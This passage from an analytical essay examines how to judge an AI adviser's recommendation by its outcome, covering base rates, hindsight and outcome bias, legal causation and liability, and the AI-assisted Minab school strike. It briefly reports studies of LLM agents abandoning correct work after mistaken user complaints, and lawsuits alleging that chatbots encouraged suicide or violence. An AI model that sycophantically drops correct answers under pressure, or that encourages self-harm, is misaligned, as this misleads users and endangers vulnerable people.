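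| | Failure rate, good adviser | Failure rate, poor adviser | Probability of a good adviser after one success | After one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decisions | 20% | 50% | 62% | 29% |
| Rare disasters | 1% | 5% | 51% | 17% |

A poor adviser avoids disaster 95% of the time, so avoiding it once is almost no evidence that the adviser is good. To become 90% confident that the adviser is good, the ministry would need five successes in a row on ordinary decisions, but 54 in a row on decisions where disasters are rare. OECD countries typically have one systemic crisis every 43 years, and at that rate 54 successes would take more than 2,300 years.

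A disaster is much more informative, but it doesn't prove that the adviser is bad. With these numbers, one disaster in six follows a good adviser's recommendation. A ministry that began 95% confident in the system, perhaps because of its performance in tests, should still be 79% confident after a disaster.

The foreign loan makes the success in the bank case even weaker evidence that the adviser is good. Let's say the loan had a 90% chance of ending the run whatever the minister did, and the advice mattered only in the other 10% of cases. With the ordinary success rates of 80% and 50%, the run would then end 98% of the time under a good adviser and 95% under a poor one. The success raises the ministry's confidence that its adviser is good from 50% to only 51%. If the run had continued despite the loan, that confidence would have fallen to 29%, the same as without the loan.

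### Knowing how it ended

People usually conclude much more than this from a single result. One reason is hindsight bias, which makes a known outcome seem to have been predictable.

Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the classic experiments. Students read a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, then estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. One group didn't learn how the war ended. Each of the other four read a different ending, presented as true.

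Students who didn't know the ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. Those who read that the Gurkhas had won gave a Gurkha victory 38%, compared with 21% from students who didn't know the ending. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four stories, and the reported ending seemed more likely in every one, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

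The ending students read also changed which facts they considered important. For example, the account said that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who read that the British had won rated this fact's relevance at 5.8 out of 7, compared with 4.1 from those who read that the Gurkhas had won. Similarly, the AI system's paragraph about the risk to the payment system could look like padding if the closure went well and like an ignored warning if it didn't.

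In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as they would have if they hadn't known the ending. They still overestimated what they would have known.

Replications of this second experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures for the 1975 paper. The success had 890 participants and an average effect of $d = 0.60$, a difference of 0.6 standard deviations between the groups. But Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and their pooled estimate was only 0.12. Hundreds of studies have reported hindsight bias in other settings, so it is probably real, but its size in experiments like Fischhoff's is uncertain.

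### Judging the decision by its result

Outcome bias is a separate problem. People rate a decision differently depending on how it turned out, even when they know exactly what the odds were.

To isolate the outcome's effect on how people judge a decision, Baron and Hershey told students the odds. In one case, a 55-year-old man has chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve it and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. Students rated the decision 0.85 if the operation succeeded and −0.05 if the man died, on a scale from −3 to 3. They also rated the choice made by the man with the 80% chance of $300, giving it 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost, on a scale from −30 to 30.

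The first medical experiment had only 20 participants, each of whom saw both endings. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people and showed each person only one ending. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a large effect ($d = 1.10$). The effect was smaller but still substantial when the patient made the decision ($d = 0.77$).

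*Twin-2K-500* (2025) used the same story in a survey of more than 2,000 people. The decision's average rating was 1.66 after a success and 0.88 after a death. The people who read about the death had apparently been told the risk was 2% instead of 8%. If so, they rated the decision lower even though it was the better one.

Some of these people may not have been making a mistake by their own standards. Baron and Hershey asked eight of their students whether the outcome should count, and seven said no. In the larger replication, most people thought it should. Only 44 said it shouldn't, and even they rated successful decisions higher ($d = 0.64$). An inquiry that ignores the result when rating the AI system's advice may therefore have to explain why to the public.

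Expertise probably won't protect the inquiry from bias, because experts' theories strongly influence how they judge history's near misses. A 2019 study in *Clinical Medicine*, cited in Schachtman Law's *Hindsight Bias*, concluded that hindsight bias critically affects how clinicians judge the quality of past care from case notes.

### AI models as judges

An inquiry could ask an AI model to judge the advice instead, but models can have biases too. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases, including hindsight bias, in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*. They found each bias in at least some of the models.

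Newer models did better in one test. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, gave models everyday situations and asked how likely a certain outcome was. In some runs the model knew the outcome, and Jhang told it to judge from the situation alone. In those runs, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave slightly lower estimates than when they didn't know the outcome, which is the opposite of hindsight bias.

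But the wording of the request affected the estimates. Without the instruction to set the outcome aside, Sonnet's estimates were 3.9 percentage points higher. Asking Gemini, at its higher reasoning setting, for five weighted estimates instead of one raised its hindsight estimates by about 4.5 points relative to its foresight estimates. Jhang also cites a 2026 study by Matsuura and colleagues in which models comparing patients' histories showed shifts that looked like hindsight bias.

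Jhang asked for probabilities, not ratings of decisions, so a model could pass this test and still have outcome bias. A ministry can easily check its own AI judge for this bias. It writes two versions of the file on the closure, identical except that the run ends in one and continues in the other, and has the model rate the advice 50 times from each version. If the average ratings differ by more than chance would explain, the outcome is affecting the model's ratings.

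### Putting the forecast in writing

People find it hard to reconstruct what they would have thought before they knew the ending, so the safest approach is to write it down beforehand. For the bank closure, the ministry should have the AI system record:

- the probability that the run will be over by day seven, for each option the minister is considering
- the reasons, including the facts and assumptions they depend on
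- signs that should appear along the way, with dates
- what would show that the advice was wrong

The signs are especially useful because they give the ministry more than one result to learn from. Suppose the system makes ten such forecasts, and eight come true. If a good adviser gets each one right 80% of the time and a poor adviser 50%, the likelihood ratio is

$$1.6^8 \times 0.4^2 \approx 6.9$$

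Starting from an even prior, this raises the probability to 87%, compared with 62% after a single success. The real figure would be lower because ten forecasts about one closure aren't independent. If depositors calm down, several of the forecasts will probably come true together.

Signs can also help separate the effect of the closure from that of the loan. The system might predict that the street price of foreign currency will start falling by day two, as people stop trying to get their savings out of the country. If it falls then, before anyone has heard about the loan, the closure probably helped.

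A vague forecast is useless for judging advice by its outcome. "The situation should stabilise" will seem right after almost any outcome, and an adviser who expects someone to check the forecast has a motive to be vague. The ministry should therefore insist that forecasts include numbers and dates.

There is some evidence from AI agents that the timing of the record matters. The poker player Annie Duke recommends writing down what you believe, why, and how sure you are before you see the result. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, Bui (2026) applied her advice by having Gemini models record their main claims, the evidence for them and their confidence before reading a user's complaint about their work.

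In one code-review test without the record, mistaken complaints made the models abandon correct work 9% to 28% of the time, depending on the model. This almost never happened when the record was written before the models read the complaint, but writing the same record afterward recovered very little of the benefit. A complaint isn't quite the same as a bad outcome, but both can make earlier evidence look weaker than it was.

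### Reviewers who don't know the ending

Another remedy is to have reviewers rate the advice without knowing the outcome. *Counsel* (2026) does this with an AI judge that scores each step of an agent's work. The judge gets only the information the agent had at that step.

It is hard to find human judges who don't know the outcome. Everyone in the country knows how the bank run ended, and foreign experts may too. An AI model whose training data stops before the crisis has no information about the outcome, provided it can't search the web. Telling a newer model to ignore the outcome is a weaker safeguard.

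Reviewers who aren't told the outcome may still be able to infer it from the file. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) found that AI models diagnose patients much more easily from histories written after the hospital stay, by people who knew the diagnosis, than from what staff had recorded on arrival. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) found a similar problem in the UK Employment Tribunal, where models that seemed to predict rulings were partly relying on phrases from texts written after the decision. An inquiry should therefore give its reviewers the original memos and deposit figures, and no summaries written later.

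*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) labels each piece of evidence with a random four-character code to catch leaks when a model works through a medical case in stages. If the model cites a code before the matching evidence has been released, it must have seen something it shouldn't have. An inquiry could label its documents in the same way.

If reviewers never see the result, they also miss whatever they could properly learn from it. For example, a crash of the payment system might lead investigators to a warning that the AI system had left out of its advice. The simplest solution is to review the advice twice. Reviewers first rate it without knowing the result and sign their ratings. They then learn the result, and if they want to change a rating, they have to say which new fact about the original decision justifies the change. The same procedure would help a court decide whether someone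 took reasonable care.

### The option nobody tried

Even if the record of forecasts is perfect, a large part of it can never be checked. The minister closed the banks, so nobody can find out whether the system was right about what would have happened if they had stayed open.

In a hypothetical case, two AI systems both give the run an 85% chance of ending if the banks close. System A gives it a 30% chance of ending if the banks stay open, and system B gives it 80%. A closure costs the economy $2 billion, and a run that continues costs $10 billion.

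| | Expected cost of closing | Expected cost of staying open | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | $2bn + 0.15 × $10bn = $3.5bn | 0.70 × $10bn = $7bn | Close |
| System B | $2bn + 0.15 × $10bn = $3.5bn | 0.20 × $10bn = $2bn | Stay open |

The two systems would give opposite advice. If the minister closes the banks and the run ends, their forecasts of what happened are equally good. The result can't show which system was right about what would have happened if the banks had stayed open, and the case for closing them depends on that.

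Baron and Hershey avoided this problem in their gambles by telling people what the rejected option would have paid. This information also affected the ratings. Students rated the choice of a safe $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. Baron and Hershey point out that in medicine, the result of the rejected option is usually unknown.

The ministry can test some of the system's other forecasts about open banks, for example by comparing predicted and actual withdrawals for the last morning before the closure. It can also check how accurate the system's forecasts were when the minister chose an option that the system had opposed. Neither test shows what would have happened that week if the banks had stayed open, but a system that is often wrong about the options it opposes should get less credit for recommending the closure.

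### Low stakes and high stakes

For smaller decisions, the ministry can try both options. If the system advises on how much cash to send to each bank branch, officials can follow its advice at half the branches, chosen at random, and do something else at the others. After a few months they will have a good idea of whether its advice is worth following.

In 2021 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a setting as low-stakes when no small number of decisions matters much, so people care only about an AI system's average performance over a long period. If the system makes mistakes, they have time to notice and retrain it before the losses add up. A good average isn't enough in a high-stakes setting, because a single error can do irreversible damage.

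The skills a system shows on cash deliveries may not carry over to a bank run, and a serious risk can go unnoticed even over a long record on the same kind of decision. For example, a system might save the ministry $1 million on each of 999 decisions but lose $20 billion each time it fails. If it fails on average once in a thousand decisions, the failures cost an average of $20 million per decision, about twenty times what the system saves. It would still have a 37% chance of getting through 999 decisions without a failure.

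## Responsibility when the cause cannot be proved

Suppose the payment system had crashed on the second day of the closure, shops had gone bankrupt, and the run had started again as soon as the banks reopened. People who lost money would sue, and a judge would have to rule without waiting for historians to agree on what would have happened if the banks had stayed open.

Courts have rules for such cases, and causation is only one part of them. A person can cause a loss and owe nothing, and occasionally a person has to pay for harm they probably didn't cause.

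### What an adviser answers for

Someone who sues for negligence normally has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty to take care, breached it by being careless, and so caused harm that the law compensates. If the governor gave sensible advice that turned out badly, there was no breach, even if the advice caused the closure. A blogger whose careless post impressed the minister probably owed the minister no duty.

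Careless advisers aren't liable for every loss that follows from their advice. In Khan v Meadows (2021), a doctor negligently led a woman to believe that she did not carry the gene for haemophilia. Her son was born with haemophilia and also has autism. She would have ended the pregnancy if she had known the truth, so she would not have faced the costs of either condition but for the doctor's mistake. But she recovered only the extra costs of the haemophilia, according to Mondaq's *What is the scope of duty in clinical and other professional negligence*. She had consulted the doctor to find out whether she carried the haemophilia gene, and any pregnancy involves some chance of autism.

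The same seven judges applied this reasoning to financial advice in the UK Supreme Court's *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton UK LLP* (2021). From 2006, the accountants Grant Thornton wrongly told a small building society that it could use "hedge accounting", which kept changes in the value of its interest rate swaps from showing in its accounts. These swaps were contracts meant to protect the society if borrowing became more expensive. When the firm realised its mistake in 2013, the corrected accounts showed that the society had too little capital, and the society paid £32.7 million to get out of the swaps.

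The lower courts had awarded nothing for this cost. The Supreme Court asked what the advice was for. The society had wanted to know whether it could use hedge accounting to run its business within the capital rules, and it lost money because it could not. The loss was therefore the accountants' responsibility. But the society had also been too ambitious in how it matched swaps to mortgages, so the court halved the damages. Mondaq reports that the society also had to give credit for £5.96 million it had gained on the mortgages, which left

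$$\frac{£32.7\text{m} - £5.96\text{m}}{2} \approx £13.4\text{m}$$

Judges can check such a result by asking whether the client would have suffered the same loss if the advice had been correct. Paul Hastings' *Supreme Court clarifies approach to determining the scope of the duty* describes the earlier case about property valuers that this check comes from. Suppose a valuer puts a building at £12 million when it is worth £8 million, and a bank lends £10 million against it. The property market then falls, the building loses £3 million in value and sells for £5 million, and the bank loses £5 million. With a correct valuation, the bank would not have made the loan. But if the building had been worth £12 million, the same fall would still have cost the bank £1 million, so the valuer is liable for only £4 million.

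For AI advice, this makes the ministry's question very important. If the ministry asked only whether the payment system could survive a seven-day closure, and the AI system wrongly said yes, the developer might be responsible for the crash but not for the renewed run. That could hold even if the minister would have kept the banks open after an honest answer. If the ministry asked what it should do about the panic, the developer might be responsible for both.

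### Other people's choices

The harm must also be foreseeable, meaning that a reasonable person in the defendant's position could have expected something like it. Someone else's later choice can break the chain between a careless act and the harm. Hart and Honoré, who first described the NESS test, thought that a free and deliberate human act usually does this.

The developer would probably have little success arguing that the minister chose freely, because the purpose of the advice was to guide that choice. The building society's managers also chose to buy the swaps, but the court reduced the damages instead of refusing them. The case would be different if the minister had used the recommendation as a pretext to freeze the opposition's bank accounts.

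Developers have a better argument when a user conceals a plan. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* covers a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged a mass shooting at Florida State University in 2025. OpenAI replies that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

### Two hunters and one pellet

In 1945, Charles Summers went quail hunting in California with Harold Tice and Ernest Simonson. Both men fired in his direction at about the same time, and a pellet hit him in the eye. They used the same size of shot, so nobody could tell whose pellet it was. In Summers v. Tice (1948), the Supreme Court of California held both men liable, because each had been careless and neither could prove the pellet wasn't his.

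The court thought it unfair for an injured man to get nothing merely because two people had wronged him instead of one. It added that defendants are usually better placed to show who caused an injury. That reason is weak here, since the hunters knew no more than Summers did. The ruling also made one man pay for an injury he didn't cause. There was a 50% chance that each man had fired the pellet, just short of the usual standard of proof. With ten careless hunters, the chance for each would have been 10%.

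The House of Lords faced a similar problem in Fairchild v Glenhaven (2002). Several workers had mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after more than one employer had carelessly exposed them to it. Doctors could not determine which exposure was responsible. The Court of Appeal rejected the claims because no worker could prove that any particular employer had caused the disease. The Lords allowed the claims, holding that it was enough for an employer to have materially increased the risk.

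Critics worry about where this stops. In 2006 the Lords decided that each employer should pay only in proportion to the risk it had created, but within months Parliament made each of them liable for the whole loss in mesothelioma cases. Then, in Sienkiewicz v Greif (2011), a factory had raised a woman's risk of mesothelioma by only 18% above the risk from asbestos in the ordinary air. If asbestos never prevents the disease, the probability that the factory caused her illness was

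$$\frac{0.18}{1.18} \approx 15\%$$

and the factory's owner still had to pay in full. Lord Brown, one of the judges, warned that the law departs from the but-for test at its peril.

The strongest argument for these rules is that without them, employers could expose workers to asbestos and escape liability because other employers had done the same. Similarly, if the AI system and the governor both gave the minister reckless advice, and nobody can tell which one persuaded the minister, a court could follow Summers and require each side to prove that its advice did not. The rule fits less well if another possible cause involves no wrongdoing, such as depositors losing faith for reasons unrelated to the closure.

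The sceptic's first premise, that nobody can blame a decision without knowing what would have happened otherwise, is therefore false for legal liability. But the judges in these cases were deciding who should bear the loss when the cause was unknown, and Fairchild did not establish which employer's asbestos had made a worker ill.

### Presumptions in European law

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies a similar idea: makers must pay for damage from defective products even if they took care. The directive covers software, including AI systems (Council of the EU, 2024). It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states must have national laws ready by then (European Parliament, *Liability for defective products*). Some are late, including Austria, whose government had not yet put a bill before parliament on 4 December, according to *Neue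 Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But in some situations the court has to presume part of this unless the defendant disproves it.

| What the court presumes | When |
|---|---|
| The product was defective | The defendant withheld evidence it had to disclose, the product broke mandatory safety rules, or it obviously malfunctioned |
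| The defect caused the damage | The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect |
| Either or both | Proof is excessively difficult, for example because of technical complexity, and the claimant shows that the defect or causal link is likely |

The second presumption is of little use for a unique decision, because courts are supposed to judge what is typical mainly from similar cases. The third could help, since it needs no similar cases and the claimant doesn't have to explain the AI system's inner workings. The law firm Freshfields, in *Product risks today*, criticises this presumption as remarkably friendly to claimants. The firm expects courts to skip taking evidence by declaring a case too complex, and considers "likely" a low standard.

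Keeping records also benefits the developer, because if the law requires a product to log its operation and the product can't, the court presumes that it was defective.

However, most victims of a bad bank closure could not use the directive. It covers only individuals, and only for death, injury, damage to property that isn't used only for work, and loss of private data. A shopkeeper bankrupted by the closure has lost only money, which the directive doesn't cover. The family of a patient who died because a pharmacy couldn't take her card might have a claim. The minister's part in the closure would not reduce what the developer owed them, but the developer could argue that the advice was information, which the directive does not treat as a product.

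The proposed AI Liability Directive would have suited the shopkeeper better. As EUbusiness explains, it covered companies as well as individuals, and any kind of damage that national law compensates. If a developer had broken a relevant obligation, and the breach was reasonably likely to be linked to the AI system's performance, the court could have presumed causation. But a Council of the EU (2024) document, in its questions to member states, describes the presumption as covering only part of the causal link. The shopkeeper would still have had to prove that the advice led to the closure and that the closure ruined the shop.

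The European Commission proposed this directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 to simplify EU law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the European Parliament split over it in October 2026. Socialists and Greens want AI liability rules back, while a leading centre-right member said the AI Act was enough.

In December 2026, the news site Transformer reported on a US discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, which would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A recommendation that an official then carries out may not count as such an action.

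### Chatbots and suicide

American courts are hearing claims that an AI system's words led someone to act. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024. He had become emotionally dependent on one of the company's chatbots. A federal judge allowed most of the claims to proceed in May 2025. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot caused his death.

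The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025, with claims of wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence (Watwe, 2025, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*). OpenAI answered that ChatGPT had not caused his death. According to ThePrint, it said that he had shown serious risk factors for several years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also blamed his misuse of the platform (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*).

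Under California law, the defendant's conduct must have been a "substantial factor" in bringing about the harm, but it needn't have been the only one. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) applies this test to chatbots. His earlier suicidal thoughts make it more likely that he would have died anyway, but they also make a careless reply more dangerous. The referrals count in OpenAI's favour, but they don't show what effect the other messages had. As in a client's claim against a solicitor, the useful comparison is probably with a safer chatbot rather than no chatbot.

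A San Francisco judge coordinated the Raine case with about a dozen others in January 2026. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that he paused the cases until a trial judge was assigned. A separate federal suit over a man's suicide is going ahead, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

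A newer suit is closer to the bank case. In October 2026, the parents of a woman with epilepsy alleged that ChatGPT had designed the schedule she followed to come off her anti-seizure medication before she died (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). Her death was a single event, but many other patients have come off such drugs, so doctors can say how dangerous the schedule was with more confidence than anyone can for a closure.

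### Whom people blame

Judges and juries often rely on common sense about causes, so it matters how ordinary people judge AI systems. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, examined this in five online studies with British and American participants. They recruited 50 people for the first study, 159 for the second and 160 for each of the others. Participants read about an AI system that hacked bank accounts, then rated each party from 0 to 100 on several questions, including how far it caused the loss and how much blame it deserved.

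The second study varied how much the AI system decided for itself. With low agency, the user told it to make money by hacking. With medium agency, the user only told it to make money, and it chose to hack. With high agency, it chose the goal as well.

| Average rating | Low agency | Medium agency | High agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system as a cause | 62 | 80 | 78 |
| User as a cause | 82 | 51 | 48 |
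| Blame for the AI system | 47 | 74 | 73 |
| Blame for the user | 87 | 50 | 49 |

Ratings changed sharply once the AI system chose the method, but hardly changed further when it also chose the goal. In the low-agency story, participants thought the loss would have been about as unlikely without the user as without the AI system, yet they rated the user as more of a cause, so they were evidently not just applying the but-for test.

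The third study reversed the roles, with the AI system giving the instruction and a person doing the hacking. Participants rated the person as the greater cause, by 83 to 57 when the AI system had specified hacking and by more than 90 to less than 30 when it hadn't. This is closer to the bank case, although the minister received advice about a lawful policy rather than an order to commit a crime. The result suggests that people would hold the minister more responsible than the system.

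Some of the changes in ratings are hard to justify. In the fifth study, the medium-agency story described the AI system as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. The user did nothing different, but their average rating as a cause fell from 51 to 25. In the fourth study, adding a careless developer to the story also lowered the user's ratings, while the AI system's stayed about the same. A lawyer could presumably help a client just by describing more of the other parties involved.

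### Nobody to blame, or the wrong person

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines that learn can leave nobody responsible for what they do. We normally blame people for a machine's behaviour only if they could predict and control it. The makers and operators of a machine that keeps learning can't fully do either, so Matthias thought it would be unjust to blame them.

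One reply is that the makers still decide whether to sell an unpredictable machine, and for what purpose. A tiger's owner can't predict what it will do, but can choose not to keep it. The European directive follows this reasoning, since a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. Carro and Lagnado found that people readily hold developers responsible, even when the AI system carries out the harmful act.

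Neither point fully answers Matthias. The directive ensures that somebody pays, but a developer who took every reasonable precaution may have done nothing wrong, and people's willingness to blame the developer doesn't show that the developer deserves blame. Perhaps we should accept that some disasters involving AI systems, like earthquakes, are nobody's fault, as long as the victims get compensation.

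The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has the opposite worry. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that the nearest human often absorbs the blame for a failure of the whole system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. One example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Investigators put much of the blame on the operators, but a light on the control panel had misled the operators. The light showed that a valve had received the signal to close, not that it had closed.

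The nearest human does sometimes deserve the blame, if that person had enough information, time and authority to refuse. A finance minister who can question the system and telephone the governor is in a strong position to refuse, unlike a junior official who has two minutes to approve a recommendation and no access to the reasons for it. British public authorities remain legally responsible in either case, as Huq argues. That protects the victims, but it could let a careless developer avoid paying unless the authority can recover the money under its contract.

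### Does credit work like blame?

If the run ends, the developer will want credit. Credit seems to require some of the same conditions as blame. The advice must have contributed to the outcome, and it must have been good advice when the system gave it; otherwise the developer was only lucky.

People are nonetheless stricter about credit than about blame in one respect. The philosopher Joshua Knobe asked people about a company chairman who starts a profitable programme and doesn't care how it affects the environment. When the programme harmed the environment, 82% said he had harmed it intentionally, but when it helped, only 23% said he had helped intentionally, and people thought he deserved very little praise. By this standard, a developer who sold the system purely for profit could deserve plenty of blame for a disaster but little praise for a rescue.

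The developer will probably find it easier to claim credit than others will to prove blame, because nobody sues to challenge a claim of credit. Salvage law is an exception, because a crew that tries to rescue a ship normally earns a reward only if the attempt has a useful result, and the reward depends partly on the crew's skill. A ministry could write a similar rule into its contract, but it would have to decide how to measure success when the foreign loan may have ended the run.

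The developer should at least have to use the same argument whether the closure works or fails. If it says after a disaster that the minister decided freely and the system only gave advice, it can't fairly claim after a success that its system saved the banks. An adviser's degree of responsibility for the closure also doesn't depend on the outcome.

An AI system can be a cause of harm, and we can call its advice good or bad, as we do with a weather model's forecasts. But moral blame usually requires someone who understands why an act was wrong and could have acted on that understanding, and philosophers disagree about whether any AI system meets this condition. The system also has no money to pay damages unless the law gives it some, so for now the shopkeeper would have to sue the developer or the government.

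## Three military decisions in which a computer system was blamed

The bank closure is invented, so its facts can be as clear as the example requires. Investigators of a real decision have only surviving records and what witnesses choose to tell them. People have blamed a computer system for each of three American military incidents: a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026; a plan to board a Chinese ship that spring; and the shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988.

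### What happened in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, at least one American missile hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* reports that Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian deaths, has confirmed the names of 157 of the dead, 123 of them children. The school had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard base and still shared a walled compound with it.

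US officials say anonymously that the missile was American. President Trump said in the summer, "I don't think it was us." *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had still not released its findings on 26 November. Bloomberg had learned in October that the investigators' report had been nearly finished for months, and that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted to delay its release until after the November elections (Crust News, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*, 2026).

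Most of what we know about the causes therefore comes from leaks. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) and *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarise what officials told Bloomberg in September. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report. Erfan's headline mentions only AI as a cause, but the article lists outdated intelligence and staff cuts as well as over-reliance on AI.

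| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| By 2018 the school had its own walls, entrances and playground markings | Commercial satellite images |
| US databases still listed the site as military | Anonymous officials |
| An analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a tool with no link to the target database | Anonymous officials, in several news reports |
| Central Command's civilian-harm team shrank from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the site | Anonymous officials, through Bloomberg |
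| US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours | Widely reported |
| Some staff expected the targeting software to flag old data, and it did not | Anonymous officials, through Bloomberg |
| The software made the deaths more likely | Inference |

The software is the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. It grew out of a military project that used AI to classify objects in drone footage. The journalist Katrina Manson told the Carnegie Endowment that a colonel on the project then pushed for a single digital map of the battlefield with AI built in.

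Reports differ on what Maven did in Iran. In the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) says that staff use Maven to plan strikes in minutes instead of hours, and that it can suggest targets and help rank them. He says that Anthropic's Claude, a language model inside Maven, scans and summarises documents. According to The Decoder, Claude itself suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day.

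### An act, an omission or a faster pace

Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, think people, not Maven, chose the school long before the strike. They say the compound was probably on a target list that the United States had built up over decades. If so, commanders could have picked it from that list whether or not Maven suggested it. A suggestion from Maven could still have been an actual cause, as in other cases of preemption, but it would have made little difference.

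Others blame Maven for not flagging old data. Whether this counts as a cause depends largely on why staff expected Maven to do so. They may have read in the manual that it would, or just assumed it. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. A company would probably say this whether or not it was true, so the denial is weak evidence either way.

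Maven could hardly have flagged the analyst's note if nobody had connected Maven to the tool that held it, but it might have compared old satellite images with new ones. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence on a target and flags inconsistencies that people missed. This suggests that such a check was technically possible, but not that Palantir had promised one in February. American courts generally don't accept later repairs as proof of negligence, partly because companies might otherwise be afraid to make them.

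The software may have had its largest effect on the pace of the bombing. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Reviewers had longer than 86 seconds for each target, because many people could work at once and much of the target list was old, but officials told Bloomberg that they had far less time than in earlier wars. Commanders chose the pace, and Maven probably helped make it feasible.

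A slower campaign might still have hit the building, but perhaps not with children inside. Teachers had begun calling parents to collect their children after the first bombs fell on Tehran, and at 10:15 that morning Iranian state media announced that every school in the country would close. If American forces had reached Minab a day later, they would probably have destroyed an empty school. So without the AI system, the strike might still have happened, but most of the people it killed might have lived.

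This depends on how high a priority Minab was. The town is about 16 miles from the Strait of Hormuz, so commanders may have wanted to hit a base there in the first hours of any campaign, even if they could manage only a few targets.

### People or software?

The outdated record is the strongest candidate for a but-for cause. Military experts told Semafor that the site would not have stayed on the target list if anyone had identified it there as a school. No one used the note for almost seven years, although officials reviewed the building several times. One reason may be that the database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its replacement is years late.

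It is harder to say what the staff cuts changed. Wes Bryant, who joined the Pentagon's civilian-protection office in 2024, told the Associated Press that everyone there knew the list of protected sites was out of date, and that the cuts stopped the work of updating it. A full team would still have had to review Minab, notice the school and get it off the list before the strike. If the chances of these steps were 50%, 60% and 90%, each given the one before, the chance that the team would have prevented the strike was

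$$0.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.27$$

These percentages are invented, but they show that a cut can be reckless without probably having changed the outcome.

In March, Semafor's sources blamed people, and in September, Bloomberg's sources listed over-reliance on AI among several failures. These accounts could both be true, because an analyst's correction can get lost and a commander can then trust software that wasn't designed to find the correction. If either failure was necessary for the deaths, the other may have been too.

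Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because a simple internet search could have turned up the school. That is a fair point about what AI could do if asked to check, but the military was already using an AI-enabled system, and by the officials' account it did not catch the mistake.

Pentagon officials have an obvious motive to blame a contractor's software, but Bloomberg's sources also blamed cuts that their own defense secretary had ordered. That makes their account more believable, although they may have opposed the cuts all along.

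In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, the lawyer Crootof (2026) blames a flawed process for choosing targets, and thinks it would be a mistake to blame the technology even if an inquiry confirms that AI played a part. In Afghanistan, American strikes killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and ten civilians in 2021. She attributes both strikes to people who read ambiguous information as confirming what they expected. She also cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan.

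This is good evidence that militaries make such mistakes without AI, and good advice for anyone trying to prevent more of them, but it doesn't show whether AI made a difference in Minab. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI can speed up the same kind of mistake if it merely copies what people already do.

Crootof also explains why the victims' families may get no compensation, whoever was at fault. Neither international nor American law gives civilians a remedy for accidental harm in war, and the government protects military contractors from product liability. She proposes creating a way to compensate the victims of accidents.

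### The records that would decide

The Pentagon probably has, or could get, most of the evidence that would settle Maven's role.

| Question | Useful record |
|---|---|
| Did Maven select the site? | The dated history of the target list, and Maven's output before the strike |
| Should it have caught old data? | Palantir's contract, the manuals and the training material |
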